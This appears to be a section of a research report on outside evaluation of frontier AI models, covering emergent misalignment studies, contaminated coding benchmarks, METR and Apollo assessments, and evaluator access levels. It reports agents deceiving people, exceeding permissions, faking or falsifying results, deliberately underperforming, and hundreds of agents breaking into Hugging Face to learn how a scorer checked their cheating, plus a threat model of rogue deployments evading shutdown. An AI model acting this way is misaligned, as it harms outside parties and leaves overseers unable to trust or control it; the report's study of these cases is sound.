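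The misalignment rate depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect appeared in both sets, but the first figure alone gives an exaggerated idea of it.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open-weight models. They trained two copies of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code. The secure-code copy let them isolate the effect of the insecure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. For the sentence beginning "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending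 the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote about fetching a gun. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

The GPT-4o result held up. Among the open models, only two showed a statistically significant effect in both training runs. The gap between the copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, was 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other. For Qwen3-235B, it was 1.0 and 1.2. Three more models showed the effect in only one run. Larger models were generally more susceptible (correlation 0.67), and the two that showed the effect in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters.

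The paper's title comes from another finding, which required access to the model during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. OpenAI doesn't provide such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they could only lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to 3% of the earlier setting. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

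The "2 of 12" figure doesn't establish that emergent misalignment is rare, because it covers only insecure code, which seems to be a fairly weak trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. In their own medical experiment, early stopping also worked less often. "No effect" here means no statistically significant effect, so a small one could have been missed.

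Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to make such comparisons more reliable. They used the same procedure to fine-tune eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, then tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test items close to the subject of the training data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it hasn't generalized. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers.

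Two models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate behaved quite differently, so a single rate would not show whether a model had become deceptive or merely abusive. Domingues and colleagues also discuss earlier work in which the misalignment rate changed substantially when researchers re-scored the same answers with a different judge model or cut-off. This is a real case of the faulty-scorer problem from the 200-task example. In their own study, Domingues and colleagues use two judge models from different families and check how much the rankings depend on the cut-offs.

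But they trained each model only once on each dataset. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models gave different results in two runs, so some of the differences between these behavioural profiles may be due to chance. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training to check, because the models are open and the code is public.

Other research needs a model's internal activations, which an ordinary API doesn't return. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could use them to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward. If this result holds up, developers might be able to identify a model's weak spots before fine-tuning it.

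### Do results on open models apply to closed ones?

The largest open models resemble closed ones in showing emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with two large Qwen models, using 30 answers to each of Betley's eight questions. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment adjusted all the weights of the GPT models but trained only a small add-on for the Qwen models. Still, the effect doesn't seem to be unique to OpenAI's models.

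Small open models are a less reliable guide. A researcher who had run the insecure-code experiment only on models below 200 billion parameters might well have dismissed the original finding as a quirk of GPT-4o. This is a serious limitation because most academics can afford to train only small models. A negative result on a small model provides little reassurance about large ones, though a positive result is a reason to check them.

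Testing open models for dangerous capabilities can't show the most that current AI can do, because the best closed models are ahead. *How far behind are open models* estimates the gap by recording when a closed model first reached a given score and how many months later an open model matched it. On private benchmarks, the best open models perform about as well as the best closed models did eight to ten months earlier. Tests of open models can still show which capabilities are already available to everyone, including people who would remove the models' safeguards.

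METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks three of them "No company involvement". All three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen. METR worked in partnership with the developer on the other 12, but it doesn't accept payment for any of its evaluations.

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a test of R1 on another company's servers. METR gave an agent based on R1 76 tasks in areas such as hacking, AI research and software engineering, and gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. R1's 50% time horizon was about 35 minutes, compared with about 33 minutes for DeepSeek's previous model, V3, so R1's much longer reasoning had improved its performance very little on these tasks. R1 performed roughly as well as the best models of September 2024, and METR found no strong evidence that it introduced a new level of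 dangerous capability. In June 2025, METR again found that DeepSeek's newest models were similar to leading models from late 2024.

Without the developer's help, METR had to work out how to get the best from R1. The model had no built-in way to use tools, so METR told it to write its commands in marked blocks. METR also removed R1's long earlier reasoning from the conversation history. Both changes improved results on practice tasks. METR spent less than a week on this, described its elicitation as only moderate, and did not check whether the model was deliberately underperforming. R1's true horizon may therefore have been longer than 35 minutes.

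Open weights let METR test R1 without having to show DeepSeek its tasks, an advantage that a partnership wouldn't necessarily provide. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. An evaluator's questions to a closed model normally pass through the developer's computers, but METR could choose a different host for R1.

### How public tests go wrong

METR's caution about its tasks is part of a wider case against open testing. If a benchmark is on the internet, its answers may get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Even without the answers, developers can train their models on very similar problems. Some tests also contain information that could help someone cause harm.

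SWE-bench Verified is a clear example of the first of these problems, and also of a problem that openness helped to solve. In the original SWE-bench, from 2023, a model must fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. It is given the bug report and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model launches.

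By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark were at fault, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description.

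In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. One bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three faults. Another 5.1% of the problems had other defects.

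The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are more common. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest meaningful score on the benchmark.

Some models had nevertheless solved problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one case its reasoning mentioned a parameter, apparently learned from the software's release notes, that the hidden tests required but the bug report didn't call for. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the benchmark. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem when given only its identification number.

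These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training. They don't show how much this raised the scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI carried out another audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

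Outside researchers can publish a bad test, and a developer's experts can check it carefully and still miss many of its faults. OpenAI could find the mistakes later because the problems, tests and reference solutions were public. A developer has a strong incentive to look for faults that lower its scores, and less reason to look for faults that raise them. The first audit was unlikely to find faults that raise scores because it examined only problems that o3 tended to fail. In the second audit, engineers named weak tests, which raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Anyone who suspects that OpenAI missed more can check the public tasks.

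### Which parts should stay secret?

Evaluators usually respond to contamination by keeping some questions private, and there is some evidence that this matters. *How far behind are open models* finds that open models trail closed ones by only four to six months on public benchmarks, about half the gap on private ones. The most likely explanation is that some developers of open models train towards the public tests or fail to filter them out of their data. But the private and public benchmarks also test different skills, and faulty hosting may lower open models' scores on the private ones, so the difference between the two gaps is suggestive but not a measure of cheating.

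Outsiders can't audit private tests. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, its users might still be blaming models for failing tests that required them to guess a function's name. Secrecy can also be incomplete. The same analysis counts FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as private, but notes that OpenAI has had access to it. A double-blind test is stricter because it hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

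Evaluators can also replace old questions with new ones, ideally written after the models under test finished training. This limits contamination for a while, but makes scores from different years harder to compare, as METR found when its new tasks changed GPT-5's time horizon. An easier precaution is a canary string, an unusual piece of text that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them from training data. OpenAI recommends canary strings and password protection. Both depend on developers filtering their data, and a canary string doesn't help them find a question that somebody has pasted into a forum without the string.

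Staged release seems a better compromise for most tests. Test developers can publish the code, the scorer and a sample of questions immediately, let a few outside reviewers examine the full set, and release the rest when they retire the test. METR does part of this by publishing a few of its tasks, along with transcripts of R1 attempting some of them. It can't be as open about its private tasks, because a full log contains the question and often the answer. To keep questions secret, an evaluator therefore has to withhold or edit the records that would best explain a surprising score.

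Hazardous material may never reach the last stage, because a set of questions about repairing faulty virology experiments doesn't become safe to publish when models get too good at answering them. UK AISI explains that the Canadian institute's exception for such datasets is meant to avoid contamination as well as misuse. Someone who didn't write the questions should still check the answer key, since biologists can make the same kinds of mistakes as the software engineers who approved SWE-bench Verified. A government institute or another specialist group could do this under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many errors it found.

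## What have outside evaluators found?

METR has checked some of Anthropic's safety arguments. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR reads private evidence behind parts of these reports under a confidentiality agreement, questions Anthropic's staff and publishes its verdict. The clearest mistake METR has caught was in a survey of 16 people.

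### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could dramatically speed up dangerous science or AI development. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

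METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents at first gave a more worrying answer, and that Anthropic went back to them to clarify what they meant. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

The other fifteen had all ended up choosing "unlikely", the most reassuring answer available, which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether they each thought the chance was 40% or 1%, so the survey couldn't establish that the risk was very low. METR also objected to the reasoning, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up AI progress enormously without fully replacing anyone.

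After its questions exposed an error, METR wrote a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the survey result and add the missing word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and months of public use had passed without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone.

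In a second review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to enable a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR saw the unredacted report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and it suspected there was more. It also worried that the model might have recognized the tests. Here too, METR said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use since the launch.

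These reviews are more useful than an endorsement because METR explained which parts of the argument failed. But nobody had experience of public use yet on 5 February, when Anthropic had to decide whether the evidence was good enough to launch.

### A gap in the biological safeguards

The February risk report had a larger gap in a part that METR had not reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the problem, which Anthropic disclosed in its next report, in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the records. Its staff read the most suspicious conversations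 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. In April 2026, a valuable outside tip, rather than an evaluation, exposed a separate failure: a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work.

METR can't fairly be blamed for missing the filter gap. It had stated that it didn't review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it lacks expertise in those fields. But a reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the risk report could easily have assumed the review covered more than it did. A specialist might also have missed the gap, since nothing in the report would have directed them to the contractor platforms. Finding it would probably have required listing every way people could access the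 models and checking the filters on each one.

SecureBio, which does have the expertise, has also reported on one of Anthropic's risk reports. Such work is not yet routine. Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, though it gave outsiders a near-final version to test for several other risks. The Next Web notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so by August. That autumn, METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research.

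### Four companies, one assessment

When a developer writes a risk report, it chooses the argument and METR can only test it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question and gathered much of the evidence itself. It investigated whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going when people tried to stop it.

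Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the text a model generates as it works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities and rate of improvement, and about how staff used and monitored them. METR organized its evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed means with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did noticeably worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

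METR based its assessment of motive mostly on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. METR staff have also tested internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI and, according to METR's *Updates*, found new vulnerabilities at both.

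METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits to weaken substantially within months.

Some of this evidence was already public, but no outsider could have learned about the private incidents from system cards. The companies also gave METR information about how they built their models, which METR used to establish that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This is a good reason to think that people can catch misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. METR relied on the companies' word for other parts of the case, such as their statements that they had not intentionally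 trained this reasoning to look legible.

The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the report or its conclusions. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR acknowledges that it was still under some pressure, because any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the release of its information. METR omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report therefore shows that monitoring varied in quality but doesn't rank the companies on it.

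METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, in a separate project listed in its *Featured Research*. The median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the effect is that large, and it had distrusted Anthropic's staff survey partly because people are poor judges of how much AI changes their own work. The survey is weak evidence about how much AI is speeding up research, and even weaker evidence about rogue deployments.

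### Who attacked Hugging Face, and why

In July 2026, two months after METR published its assessment, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

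OpenAI asked the investigators to establish what the agents had done, whether they had worked together, how they had reasoned and whether they had hidden anything. The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they questioned how OpenAI had compiled the records and pointed out that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and supplied a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

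About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They were trying to cheat on a test and already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

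A faulty test contributed to this. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the permitted way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. A company that thought its agents were trying to get the answers might protect the answers better but leave the impossible tasks in place.

It is harder to say how much of this was new to OpenAI, which held all the records and was still investigating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. The assessment gave everyone else a detailed account that didn't come from the company responsible.

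That account has a serious weakness, which the investigators describe at length. They couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, or in the weeks around them, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that weren't there. A third summarized an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

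Mother Jones called this "not exactly a complete study", which is fair. The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable results, because someone can recalculate them from the records. The account of the agents' goals depends more on the AI-written summaries, although the investigators read and quoted some of the original reasoning. They believe they had a bit over 90% of the message board's activity. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small experiments.

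The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. So the investigators could explain much of what had happened without judging whether it could happen again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents.

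### What Apollo's tests could and couldn't predict

Apollo Research tries to find such tendencies before a model's release, especially scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Apollo typically gets a version of the model from before the launch, places it in invented situations where deception or sabotage would help it reach a goal, and compares its behaviour with that of earlier models. The developer then reports the results in its system card. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 of these assessments since August 2024, 12 of them for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Half of them give a fair idea of the range:

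| Model | Date | Apollo's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming |
| o1 | December 2024 | Capable of basic scheming, and used it as a strategy |
| Claude Opus 4 (early version) | May 2025 | More strategic deception than any frontier model Apollo had studied |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Sometimes underperformed on purpose; strong awareness of being tested |
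| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, above human baselines |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May 2026 | The highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | No evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in comparison models |

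Apollo's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 9 July 2026, the day after the agents set up their main message board and two days before they began the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't refute the verdict, because most of the attackers ran on a different model and cheating on a test is not the same as catastrophic scheming. Apollo's claim was also a comparison, so it would still be true if the older models would have behaved just as badly. That is a good reason not to treat "no worse than the last model" as reassurance. METR's June finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on its tasks was the more useful warning, even though METR was trying to measure something else.

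METR and Apollo also seem to disagree about what counts as good evidence. In its assessment of the four companies, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which make up much of Apollo's work. Apollo's findings of test awareness give some support to METR's caution. Apollo has also reported that its simpler early tests were of limited use for predicting the results of its more realistic ones. However, real incidents provide evidence only once a model is in use, and Apollo detected strategic deception in models well before the events of July.

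The two groups' responses to Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate the trade-off. Apollo had a pre-release version and would not give a formal verdict. METR had private documents and weeks of experience from the model's public use, and it accepted Anthropic's conclusion. These positions are compatible, but a person asking whether the launch was justified at the time would have got no answer from Apollo and a favourable answer from METR that depended partly on evidence from after the launch.

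### Did the findings change any decisions?

None of these cases shows a developer cancelling or postponing a release because of what outsiders found. Apollo's summaries of its 16 assessments don't mention any such decision. METR published both of its reviews of Opus 4.6 after the launch, and it deliberately didn't tie its assessment of the four companies to any release. The Hugging Face investigation concerned one model that was already public and another that OpenAI never meant to release. The most likely exception is Claude Opus 4, because Apollo tested an early version while Anthropic still had time to change the model. Apollo's summary doesn't record what Anthropic did with the result.

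The public record also tends to miss cases where an outside evaluator stopped a release. A system card normally accompanies a release, so a finding published in one didn't stop that release. If an outside evaluator persuaded a company to abandon a model, the company might never publish a system card for it. The number of demonstrated cases here is zero, but the true number could be higher.

Smaller effects are easier to show. METR's questions led Anthropic to plan corrections to a risk report, and the Hugging Face investigators obtained records that OpenAI hadn't originally given them. Before some earlier releases, developers fixed safety problems that the British and American institutes had found. These are improvements, but a company can correct a report or fix a safeguard without reconsidering whether to launch.

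Incidents may influence a developer's risk estimates more than outside reviews do. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". METR had criticized parts of those arguments in March but accepted the conclusion for Opus 4.6.

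Developers could make outsiders' influence much easier to judge by publishing each recommendation they receive before a release, along with what they did about it. In one precedent, METR published details of its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, together with OpenAI's follow-up.

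## How much access does a sound evaluation need?

Apollo and METR took different positions on Claude Opus 4.6 partly because Anthropic had given them different kinds of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get.

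### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Suppose a model fails a difficult hacking exercise. An evaluator with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. The evaluator can then conclude that the model failed with these particular prompts. Black-box access is much more informative if the developer switches off the filters and supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has no trained-in refusals. This lets the evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so another evaluator with better prompts might still get the model to succeed. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have been unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

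Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. If a little training lets the model solve the exercise, it was probably close to having the ability already, and a determined criminal might bring it out too. Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each next token. An evaluator who sees only text has to ask a yes-or-no question hundreds of times to learn that the model answers "yes" 3% of the time. Log-probabilities give roughly the same information from one query.

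With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's activations and fine-tune it towards any goal they can express mathematically. For example, they can look for internal signs that the model is lying or deliberately underperforming. On open-weight models, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. If an evaluator tries them all and finds no sign of an ability, that is much stronger evidence, though not proof, that the model lacks it. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, so it is less clear how much it would add there.

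Most testing of this kind looks at a model near the end of its training. According to MINT Research's newsletter, Apollo argued in July 2026 that a tendency to scheme might peak partway through training and no longer be visible by the final version. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints, the training data, and the developer's responses to warning signs. It studied checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run, fine-tuning them on specially written documents and testing them in a scenario about breaking a promise. A late checkpoint sided with the automated grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one.

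The Hugging Face investigators did not have this kind of access. Their agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. OpenAI found in its own analysis that complex cheating increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that later training reinforced it.

### What the developer says, and how long it allows

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that evaluators can use: what the training data contained, how the developer sets up the model for customers, what the developer's own tests found, and which safeguards are in place. Evaluators who see the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, might find that a refusal comes from an instruction rather than a lack of ability. From internal test results, they can learn that the developer got a higher score with a different method.

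Developers vary in how much they share. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but that assurance is useful only to someone who trusts OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the British and American institutes more about their safeguards, including how the filters work, their known weaknesses and the scores the filters gave to particular prompts.

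Evaluators often have little time. The EU Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, build better tools for the model or repeat runs that went wrong. A longer period delays the launch, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that evaluators spend a month on a version that differs from the one customers get.

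The three parts of access affect one another. Evaluators with five days can't do much with hundreds of pages of internal reports. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because they give a precise result from fewer queries. An evaluator who can only prompt the model might not find a backdoor, even with complete documentation of the training data.

### Three access levels

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels and match one to each phrase:

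| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the option to turn filters off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed test methods and settings for tools | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
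| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training goals and direct access to the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think developers could already offer AL2 without significant security risks.

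The match with the EU code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, based on what companies have disclosed about the access they give. The researchers also warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply. They describe the lowest level, AL1, as "minimal information", but it includes the design of the filters and figures on their performance. It also requires 20 business days, so the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less than AL1 in at least one respect.

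### Finding a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs

Evaluators need time partly because some dangerous failures are rare. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 runs give

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

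If a model fails in an average of one in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who carries out 1,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 runs. If customers use the model a million times a day, they will encounter the failure about a hundred times a day.

By the same formula, an evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That limit is 30 times the rate in this example.

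Now suppose that each run takes an hour and the developer's rate limit allows 50 runs at once. The evaluator would need 25 days of continuous testing to complete 30,000 runs. With a one-week deadline, they could complete 8,400 and would have a 57% chance of seeing the failure. If the developer also left on a safety filter that blocked nine out of ten failures, the evaluator would see a failure only once in 100,000 runs on average. Their chance of finding it in a week would drop to 8%.

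That last result might fairly describe the product with its filter, but it would reveal little about what happens when someone gets around the filter or when the company's own staff use the model without it. Rate limits, active filters and short deadlines all create false reassurance because they make "no failures found" a likely result even for a model that fails. A report should therefore state what failure rate the evaluator could realistically have detected, as well as the number of runs and the test conditions that STREAM already calls for.

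Evaluators can often do better than random sampling. Red teamers look for situations where failure is more likely, and log-probabilities can reveal a rare answer that sampling would miss. Log-probabilities work well for short answers, but an agent can reach the same bad outcome through many sequences of actions, and the log-probabilities for one sequence don't give the overall chance of that outcome. Repeating one prompt, even 30,000 times, only shows how the model behaves in that situation.

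### How far to trust a whole company

An evaluator with unlimited access to a model can still know little about the company that runs it. For example, an evaluator could have studied Claude's weights for months without learning that Anthropic's biological filters didn't work on its contractors' platforms.

Brundage and colleagues address this with a separate scale for audits, the AI Assurance Levels. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' levels, which describe what a developer gives an evaluator, these describe how much confidence an audit justifies in a company's claims, including claims about its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

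AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further but are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

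Higher assurance requires deeper access, both to the model and to the company that develops it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's training processes, review records of how it allocates computing power and makes decisions, and interview its staff. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. A new version of a model or a change to its surrounding software can make an accurate finding misleading within days.

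### Why developers limit access

Deeper access can expose a company's designs. Someone with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of its weights. An evaluator who knows how to get past a filter has information that criminals could use if it leaked, and an evaluator with access to a helpful-only model could misuse it. People who work with several developers may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

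Outside testing also takes staff time. Someone has to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and the people with the right experience may be busy with the launch.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems. Evaluators can work at the developer's offices, or they can use many grey-box and some white-box methods through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Companies in other industries already protect secrets with temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements, and appoint one person to coordinate an outside assessment.

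They also argue that because companies already volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. This is less convincing, because a company may find a week of black-box testing worthwhile and still lose more than it gains from a month of white-box testing. Much of the benefit of deeper testing goes to the public, while the company bears most of the cost and the risk of a leak.

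### When tests reached real systems

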